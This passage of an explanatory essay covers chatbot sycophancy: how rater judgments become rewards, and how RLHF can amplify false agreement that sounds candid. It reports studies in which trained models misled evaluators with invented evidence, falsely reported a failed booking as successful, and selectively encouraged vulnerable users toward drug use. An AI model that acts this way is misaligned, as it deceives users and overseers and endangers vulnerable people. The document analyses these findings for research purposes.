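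In three of the six studies, the link between prejudice and perceived authenticity was stronger when people saw the prejudice as socially unacceptable. This gives some support to White and Crandall's more specific explanation: "People call 'authentic' what they agree with but feel they cannot express." They argue that calling such a remark authentic lets people defend a view they would hesitate to voice themselves.

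If the same thing happens with chatbots, false candor should work best when the user privately agrees with the blunt remark. The second assistant in the meal-kit example told the owner that most people lack the nerve to try a plan like hers. She may already think her cautious friends are timid, but feel it would be rude to say so. The remark would then sound like a truth that others are too polite to mention, even though it pleased the only person reading it and risked offending no one.

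### Praise and agreement in chatbot answers

Research on human speakers suggests that agreement can seem more or less sincere depending on what accompanies it. Sun and Wang (2026) tested this with chatbots in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They recruited 250 Americans to discuss driverless cars, a topic on which an earlier survey had found opinion fairly evenly divided, and analyzed data from the 224 who passed their quality checks.

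Each person talked to one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. All four opened with a neutral overview of driverless cars and asked for the person's opinion. Two then adapted to that opinion, arguing only the benefits with supporters and only the risks with skeptics. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one chatbot was warm and full of praise, saying things like "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional. The conversations lasted 5.8 minutes on average.

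Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity, meaning how sincere and unfeigned it seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Adapted to the user | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting to the user lowered perceived authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot was full of praise and raised it by 0.38 points when the tone was neutral. These effects nearly canceled out, so adapting made no significant difference overall (p = 0.81), but its effect depended significantly on tone (interaction p = 0.033).

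That result is only suggestive. The interaction accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Sun and Wang do not report separate tests of the two gaps, but going by their standard errors, the 0.48-point drop is about 1.7 times its standard error and the 0.38-point rise about 1.3 times, while researchers usually look for a ratio of about 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tone changes how agreement comes across than that neutral agreement makes a chatbot seem more sincere.

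Sun and Wang measured authenticity by asking whether the chatbot's responses felt "artificial", whether its messages seemed "insincere", and whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". They reversed the scores, so a high rating means participants did not think the chatbot was faking. Someone could reject all three descriptions without believing that the chatbot had volunteered its real opinion, so the measure is better evidence of when agreement looks fake than of when an answer sounds candid.

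Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Sun and Wang report an overall average of 4.25 for the same scale, but all four averages in the table are lower. Participants rated the praising chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, although it is about the size of its standard error. The difference was larger in a pilot test (5.22 against 4.52). If many participants in the main experiment barely noticed the praise, the experiment was a weak test of its effect.

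Even so, the pattern fits Cheng and colleagues' tentative finding that agreement raised moral trust less when the reply was friendly. A friendly tone isn't the same as praise, but two experiments with different topics and questions found that agreement helped a chatbot more when its style was plainer.

Suspicion of a reporting bias could explain part of this. Constant praise makes a chatbot look eager to please, and adapting to the user's opinion confirms that impression. A chatbot that praises the user but still presents both sides is harder to see as a flatterer. Sun and Wang similarly suggest that people accept a single friendly cue but start to suspect a motive when several occur together.

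Participants' comments illustrate both reactions. Sun and Wang counted 26 people who expressed skepticism about the chatbot that praised and adapted, and one of them compared it to a "yes man". A man who had talked to the neutral chatbot that adapted, which didn't praise him, noticed that it agreed with him but doubted that its programming was the reason. "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars," he wrote.

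#### Effects on trust

Sun and Wang report that neutral agreement raised trust, while agreement with praise lowered it. The evidence is indirect. They fitted a statistical model in which tone and stance affect perceived authenticity, and authenticity in turn affects trust. The model linked them to ratings of the chatbot's competence, feelings of attachment to it, and intentions to use it again. But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same survey, so people who already trusted the chatbot may have been less inclined to call it fake.

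Agreement also had an advantage that did not depend on seeming authentic. Participants felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the chatbot adapted to them. This irritation and fault-finding, which psychologists call reactance, averaged 2.09 with the adapting chatbots and 2.75 with the balanced ones. Praise also made the chatbot seem more like a person, which was associated with greater trust. A chatbot that flatters and agrees can therefore seem somewhat less sincere and still be pleasant enough that people keep using it.

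The neutral chatbot that adapted may also have entrenched opinions the most. After talking to it, 72.9 percent of people who had started with a positive or negative view held that view at least as strongly as before. The figures were 67.9 percent for the praising chatbot that adapted, 60.4 percent for the praising one that stayed balanced, and 57.1 percent for the neutral one that stayed balanced. This comparison was exploratory, and Sun and Wang report no significance test for it. The percentages also include people whose opinions had not changed, so they don't show how many people became surer.

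#### Limits of the experiment

Driverless cars are not very personal or divisive, and no one could check whether the chatbot's overall verdict was true. The neutral chatbots were also more formal than the praising ones, and Sun and Wang acknowledge that informality, alone or combined with praise, could have produced the interaction.

The opening overview may have made adaptation easier to spot than it usually is. All participants saw the chatbot present both sides before they gave an opinion, so an attentive person could notice if it later dropped one. Many users instead state their opinion in their first message. If the chatbot agrees straight away, they have no earlier answer to compare, so its agreement may look less suspicious.

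### Four ways to endorse the same plan

Return to the plan that loses $20 on every customer. Suppose an assistant has worked out the loss but wants to endorse the plan anyway. It could write any of these replies:

1. "What a brilliant and courageous plan! You're absolutely right, and you should go ahead."
2. "The plan is sound. Proceeding with it would be reasonable."
3. "To be honest, the plan is sound, and you should go ahead."
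4. "The logo looks a little dated. Otherwise, the plan is sound, and you should go ahead."

All four answers are equally dishonest, because in each one the assistant endorses a plan it believes will lose money. They differ only in the cues the owner can use to judge whether the assistant means it.

| Reply | Cue | Evidence from the chatbot experiments described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise | Warmth and compliments | Sun and Wang tested praise with agreement, and it had the lowest authenticity rating |
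| Neutral agreement | A flat, professional tone | Sun and Wang tested a neutral tone with agreement, and it had the highest rating |
| "To be honest" | An announcement of frankness | None isolates this cue |
| Trivial criticism | Apparent willingness to disagree | None isolates this cue |

If Sun and Wang's results apply to business plans, the owner is more likely to see through the gushing reply than the neutral one. That is only a guess, because their participants discussed a public issue, driverless cars, and the chatbots did not give advice that there was reason to think was wrong. The owner also has more at stake in her plan than most people have in driverless cars, so she could find even the gushing reply easier to believe.

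There is less evidence about the phrase "to be honest". White and Crandall note that politicians and television contestants defend offensive remarks by presenting them as honest or frank, but the studies above measured reactions to the opinions, not to such phrases. People often say "to be honest" before something unwelcome, so it might lead the owner to expect bad news and find the approval that follows more convincing. It might equally make her wonder whether the assistant is usually honest. A dishonest speaker can use the phrase as easily as an honest one, so it should not raise a careful listener's trust.

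The research on bluntness has the same gap. Naveed and Fain's objective persona was direct, but it also disagreed more than the ordinary model, so their experiment can't show how people react to blunt agreement. Reactions to the second assistant's original reply are even harder to predict, because it combined a promise of bluntness with flattery and agreement. Sun and Wang's results suggest that the flattery could make it seem insincere, while the research on blunt speech suggests that the rest could make it sound sincere.

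The trivial criticism may be the most deceptive of the four. Suppose the owner thinks her assistant is equally likely to be honest or a flatterer. She believes that honest assistants find some fault in 80 percent of the plans they see and flatterers in only 10 percent. When hers criticizes the logo, Bayes' rule gives:

P(honest | criticizes) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89

She would be right to trust it more if her beliefs about flatterers were accurate. But a flatterer could learn to include a small criticism in 80 percent of its replies too. She would then learn nothing from the criticism, and the probability should stay at 0.50.

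A criminal who argues for stronger law enforcement is believable because the argument goes against his own interests. An assistant that wants approval can safely criticize the logo, because the owner still hears that her plan is sound. Pointing out the $20 loss would risk that approval, so it is much better evidence of honesty. The owner could ask herself whether a criticism, if true, would be a reason to reconsider going ahead.

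## How does a judgment of honesty become a training signal?

The owner of the meal-kit company can simply form an impression of her assistant, but training requires a score for each answer. Developers get those scores by asking raters a question, and its wording affects how much honesty counts toward the score. In the best-documented cases, raters have judged honesty as part of a broader question about which answer is better, or have judged something easier to observe than honesty, such as whether a source supports the answer.

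### What developers have asked raters

Askell and colleagues made honesty one of three aims, alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, but their raters chose the more "helpful and honest" response in a single judgment. When one answer is more helpful and the other more honest, the rater has to trade the two off, and the data show only which answer the rater chose. Askell and colleagues considered honesty more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so they thought developers might be able to train parts of it without human input.

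*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses the same wording and describes how Anthropic collected a large set of comparisons that researchers still use. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness but not for honesty. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and, in more detailed instructions, asked them to fact-check specific claims, but didn't expect much checking. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though clicking a link is one of the easiest checks to make.

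OpenAI handled honesty differently when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its belief, which they could not infer. They instead tested the finished model's truthfulness, using TruthfulQA and counts of invented details in tasks such as summarizing a text. To produce the training data, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, treating helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

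So truthfulness counted for less in the ratings used to train InstructGPT than in those used to evaluate it. InstructGPT still gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. Training on ratings can evidently make a model more truthful even when truthfulness isn't the raters' priority, at least if the model wasn't very truthful to begin with.

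DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow could search the web and show raters a passage alongside its answer. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) borrowed Anthropic's three aims but replaced "honest" with "correct", because their methods did "not address honesty directly". Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning "reasonable, on topic, could be true", and whether the passage convinced them that it was correct. Neither question concerns what Sparrow believed, and a passage from an unreliable website can support a false answer.

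Even these judgments affected Sparrow's reward only indirectly. The main reward model predicted which answer raters would prefer overall. Glaese and colleagues also trained it to predict whether an answer was plausible and supported, because this helped it predict preferences. They rewarded some specific kinds of accuracy separately. For example, they had raters check whether Sparrow had claimed to have a body, and trained a second reward model to penalize such claims.

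### Honesty ratings, preferences and thumbs

In a direct honesty rating, a rater judges whether a particular answer or speaker is honest. Glaese and colleagues collected similar ratings by asking raters, after a set of test conversations, how trustworthy they had found the AI. The raters called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69 percent of conversations, compared with 54 percent for a version that could not search. These ratings were used for evaluation and did not affect the reward. None of these four papers describes a reward model that learned from a separate rating of overall honesty.

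In most of the documented training data, a rater compares answers and picks the better one overall. That choice reflects honesty only as far as the rater noticed it and cared about it. Developers have published much less about the exact questions they ask raters for the leading models of 2026, so any claim that those models learn from direct honesty ratings is an inference.

A thumbs-up button gives even less information. The user sees one answer, may or may not click, and need not have any particular quality in mind. The user is also the person whose plan or opinion is at stake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that an update to GPT-4o had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update because it was too sycophantic. It is again an inference that those clicks partly reflected how honest the answers seemed.

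### Turning choices into rewards

Developers commonly convert preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a reward *r*, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

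If the rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in rewards from the proportion *p* of raters who choose A:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they endorse the user's belief, and they prefer the endorsing answer in 62. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The fit is best when the model gives the endorsing answer a 62 percent chance of being preferred, so that answer's reward must be higher by ln(62/38), or about 0.49. This difference is the reward gap, the average reward of answers that endorse the user's belief minus the average reward of answers that don't.

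The reward gap does not depend on why raters chose as they did. It would be 0.49 whether every rater leaned slightly toward agreement or 62 raters always chose agreement and 38 never did. Raters might have enjoyed the agreement, or the users might have been right in most of the pairs. Unless the reward model can distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, it will reward agreement with both.

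Bai and colleagues checked how well their reward models' scores matched raters' choices. For the model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results fit the formula very closely. This supports the method, but a reward model that predicts raters accurately will also reproduce their mistakes.

### What goes into a rating

A simple way to think about a rating is as a weighted sum:

rating = (w_T × truth) + (w_A × agreement) + (w_M × manner) + noise

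Here truth is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and agreement is 1 if the answer matches what the rater already believes and 0 if it doesn't. Manner includes tone, length and apparent confidence. Noise covers careless mistakes and differences of taste, and it can be large. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. Collecting more ratings averages out noise, but not a bias that raters share.

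The trouble is that raters can reward truth only when they recognize it. Suppose a rater who cares about truth manages to check an answer with probability *c*. When she can't check it, she relies on her own opinion, of which she is 80 percent sure. She therefore gives an answer that agrees with her an 80 percent chance of being true and one that disagrees a 20 percent chance, a difference of 0.6. On average, her ratings will have these weights:

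- weight on truth = c × w_T
- weight on agreement = w_A + (1 − c) × 0.6 × w_T

The table shows the result if she values truth at 2 points and agreement for its own sake at 0.5. The last column compares a true answer that contradicts her with a false one that agrees with her, assuming both are written in the same manner.

| Chance that she can check | Weight on truth | Weight on agreement | Average lead of the true answer |
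|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |

Her values are the same in every row, but as checking gets harder, some of the weight she meant to give to truth moves to agreement. Even if she didn't value agreement for its own sake, its weight would be about 1.1 in the last row, more than five times the weight on truth. The same reasoning leads a sensible listener to trust a source that agrees with her, and it will usually serve her well if her opinions are usually right. But it lowers the reward for a correct answer when she is wrong and most needs one.

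When an annotator reads someone else's question, the relevant agreement is between the answer and the annotator's opinion. If users and annotators share a popular misconception, an answer that endorses it will agree with both.

### What predicts raters' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated such weights from real preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which a weighted sum of these features replaces the difference in rewards. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

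Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it was more truthful, and more likely to choose it if it matched the user's beliefs and preferences. Matching the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50 to 56 percent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, half the gap in the example above.

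These weights describe correlations, and they depend on GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful. If GPT-4 was often wrong, the analysis would understate how much raters valued truth.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The crowdworkers had not expressed the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They had no personal stake in the answers, so when they preferred the false one, it was most likely because they couldn't tell which was right.

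The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 also scored the persuasive endorsement of a misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model's scores to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The results also show that the way an answer presents the truth can determine whether it gets the higher score.

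#### Newer evidence on agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so a preference for agreement may be partly justified. To examine this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) used an AI grader on three sets of human preferences. The grader judged whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer supported or challenged them. In a separate check, it matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92 percent of 299 examples.

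The datasets were Anthropic's comparisons, votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column gives the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the pairs that differed in agreeableness.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Implied reward gap |
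|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

Raters leaned slightly toward agreement in all three, though barely in Community Alignment. Earlier work by Cheng, Yu and colleagues on how models protect a user's "face" also found small differences between preferred and rejected answers in four datasets.

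Much of the preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 points in Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, it led by only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. But in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points on these invalid claims, a larger lead than on valid factual ones.

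Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so self-regard may explain some of that difference. It can't be the only explanation, because Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote their own messages. The instructions and the mix of questions also differed. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so a margin as small as 2.3 points could be due to chance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That is a fair reading, but they did not train models on these preferences. They also warn that deserved agreement can teach a model to associate agreement with reward. A reward model trained on many examples of users being praised for correct claims may also reward agreement with false claims when it can't detect the error.

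### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

How an answer sounds can keep raters from noticing its mistakes, even when they are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts using Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

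| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they may have contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five sets of instructions, so the differences in their error counts between sets are uncertain. But the gap between their count and the crowdworkers' is large for the assertive answers and much smaller for the cautious ones.

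Manner therefore affects the rating twice in the weighted sum. Raters may like a confident tone, and it may also persuade them that the answer is true. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did. An assistant that admits it doesn't know could therefore be marked down more than one that confidently makes something up.

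Reward models can make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other claimed to have searched, then said that there were 270 electors and that a candidate needed at least 250 of their votes. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward models strongly preferred the second answer. People had written both answers for the test, but the reward models had learned only from text written by language models, so this example may have been unusually hard for them.

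More recently, Naveed and Fain found low trust in their objective persona, which admitted uncertainty. This is less direct evidence of the same problem, because the persona also disagreed more, and that could also explain the low trust.

#### When an AI does the rating

Developers also use language models as raters. For example, Claude 2's reward model was trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI's judgments of harmlessness. An AI judge has no pride, but its instructions can still lead it to favor agreement.

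Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. Those for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An AI judge that applied such criteria faithfully would reward dishonest agreement.

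The team deliberately chose 20 values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Rewarding them made a small model slightly more prone to it than rewarding their opposites did. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. So the experiment shows how a well-meaning instruction can go wrong, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### Why a worker becomes a yes-man

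The economist Canice Prendergast described a similar incentive for employees in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In his model, a manager pays a worker to find something out but can check his report only against her own imperfect information. Paying more for reports that match that information encourages careful research, because two people who study the same facts should reach similar conclusions. But a worker who has some idea of what the manager thinks can also earn more by shifting his report toward her opinion.

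In a simplified version, the owner of the meal-kit company hires an analyst to estimate weekly sales of vegetarian boxes. His research points to 60, and he has heard a rumor that the owner expects about 90. We assume that his research, her opinion and the rumor about her opinion each add an error of the same typical size, and that he knows nothing else.

Her opinion is some evidence about sales, so an honest analyst should take the rumor into account. But she may be wrong about sales, and the rumor may be wrong about her opinion, so he should give the rumor a third of the weight, which makes his best estimate of sales 70. If his pay depends on matching her opinion, he needs to estimate what she thinks instead. The rumor is more direct evidence of that, so he gives it two-thirds of the weight and reports 80.

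| What the analyst knows of her opinion | Honest report | Report that maximizes his pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| A rumor that she expects 90 | 70 | 80 |
| She told him she expects 90 | 75 | 90 |

When the worker knows nothing about the manager's opinion, he earns the most by reporting honestly, because his own findings are his only clue to hers. When she has told him her estimate, he can repeat it and has no reason to report his own research, or even to do it. Prendergast concluded that firms face a trade-off. Strong rewards for matching the manager motivate workers to gather information but make their reports less honest. Flat pay removes the incentive to distort reports, but also the incentive to gather information.

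Chatbots are often in the same position as the analyst in the last row, because users state their opinions in their questions. If the same user rates the answer and can't check it, repeating that opinion is the safest way to earn a good rating. Developers face a similar trade-off, since ratings also teach models to be useful. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they penalized the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. The penalty limits how much a model can gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, much as weaker bonuses would limit how much the analyst could gain by flattering his employer.

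The analogy is weaker when a paid annotator rates the answer. The model has the user's opinion in its prompt but must predict the annotator's, and agreeing with the user will lower its reward if the annotator knows better. Prendergast's theory then predicts that the model will conform to opinions common among annotators, which may differ from the user's. The model would still learn to defer to users if annotators tried to judge each answer as the user would. Hosking and colleagues, for example, asked their annotators to imagine that they had sent the question themselves.

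Raters also differ from Prendergast's manager, who wants accurate information and uses her own opinion only to check it. They may enjoy agreement for its own sake, which would make the problem worse. But they can sometimes check an answer by running code or looking up a date, and then the model gains nothing by guessing their opinion.

Finally, Prendergast's worker knows what he found and chooses to report something else. A language model doesn't have to plan its answers this way, because training makes highly rated answers more likely. An answer of 90 gets the same rating whether the model has come to believe 90 or still estimates a different number.

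## How much does training on these ratings widen the gap?

In most of the data described so far, raters favor agreeable answers only slightly. Training may still make a model agree far more often, because it pushes the model toward the highest-scoring answers instead of matching the proportions in which raters chose them. A small difference in score can therefore greatly change how often the model gives an answer.

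### From a small reward to a large shift

Developers usually want the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model they started with. In the standard version of RLHF, they train it to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

π₀(y) is the probability of an answer y before training, and π(y) is its probability afterwards. The distance between the original and trained policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the trained policy gives. The number β sets how closely the trained policy must stay to the original. When β is small, the policy can move a long way for a little extra reward.

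At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, where r(y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives the trained policy:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

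The numbers in this example are invented. The owner of the meal-kit company asks whether her plan is sound, and the starting model can respond with an honest correction, open flattery, or false agreement that sounds candid. Raters recognize open flattery, so its reward is no higher than the correction's. The reward for false agreement that sounds candid is 0.5 higher, which means that raters prefer it to the correction 62 percent of the time. With β = 0.25, the false agreement's starting probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4.

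| Answer | Before training | Reward | Before × exp(r/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Candid-sounding false agreement | 10% | 0.5 | 0.74 | 45% |
| Honest correction | 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 43% |

Total false agreement rises from 30 to 57 percent, while open flattery falls. A developer who tested the model only for open flattery would conclude that training had made it more honest. The result depends heavily on β, since false agreement would reach only 34 percent at β = 1 but 96 percent at β = 0.1.

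### When training increases false agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when this happens. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over them. (Their paper defines β as the inverse of the β used here.) In the example, the covariance is 0.447 and Z is 1.639, so agreement rises by 0.27, from 30 to 57 percent.

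The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry more exponential weight than other answers. It also depends on how often the starting model already gives each answer. If the model had given the candid-sounding answer once in a thousand replies instead of once in ten, the same training would have raised that answer's share to less than 1 percent. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the starting model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes.

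When training pressure is weak, a simpler condition is enough. Agreement rises if the mean reward gap is positive, meaning that agreeing answers score higher on average than the rest. Under strong pressure, agreement can rise even when agreeing answers score lower on average, provided that one form of agreement scores well. For example, if raters actively dislike open flattery, so that it scores −0.5, agreeing answers average −0.17, less than the honest correction. False agreement then falls slightly under weak pressure (β = 2), from 30 to 29 percent, but rises to 52 percent under strong pressure (β = 0.25), and nearly all of it sounds candid.

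The gap comes from rater bias in comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, and average the results across pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is poor, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

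Training on these ratings doesn't necessarily widen the gap, even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 percent of the time against nine in ten corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the remaining one in ten, which are outstanding. It wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative because raters' overwhelming preference for those few corrections outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other cases.

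#### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

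The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N, is a simple substitute for training. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the team did not collect or vary ratings. The reward models may have scored agreement higher for some other reason. The researchers also instructed a model to write the two sets of answers, so the 30 to 40 percent figure may not hold for answers a model produces on its own. Since the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, the overall effect of training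 depends on which prompts developers use and how large the gaps are.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all the policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief:

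λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its other answers. In the original example, m₁ is 3.13 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is about 0.285. The table shows the effect of this penalty.

| Answer | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 20% | 12% | 6% |
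| Candid-sounding false agreement | 10% | 45% | 24% |
| Honest correction | 70% | 43% | 70% |

False agreement returns to 30 percent, as intended. But the penalty lowers both kinds of agreement by the same amount, so it doesn't change the raters' preference between them. The model is wrong as often as it was before training, but most of its wrong answers now sound honest.

The penalty also requires a way to detect both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply a stance without stating it, that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector in the example recognized only open flattery, even a penalty large enough to eliminate that flattery would leave candid-sounding false agreement at 51 percent.

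Finally, they proved their result mathematically but have not trained a model with this exact penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet measured how much of the benefit of ordinary preference training would remain after the correction.

### Early experiments with trained models

Two experiments from 2024 trained language models for approval and examined what the models learned. These are small and old models by current standards, but the experiments are still among the clearest demonstrations of the problem.

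*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote computer programs. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 problems whose correct answers they knew. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who could program judged the code, with ten minutes per program. These evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

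For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
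|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On reading questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 65.1 percent of the answers after training with the first reward model, up from 41.0 percent before. The trained model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read, and more of the faulty ones passed the evaluators' own tests.

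Because Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, the training must have caused the change. But the change was not sycophancy, since the evaluators had not told the model what they believed. The researchers also did not establish whether the model believed its wrong answers. The experiment shows that training on approval can widen the gap between seeming right and being right, which is similar but not identical to the gap between seeming honest and being honest.

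Dishonesty is easier to identify in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The error message was in the model's input, so the false claim was not an honest mistake.

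In another scenario, users described temptations such as drug use to a therapy chatbot. Some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This would hardly change an average over all users. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on existing sycophancy tests.

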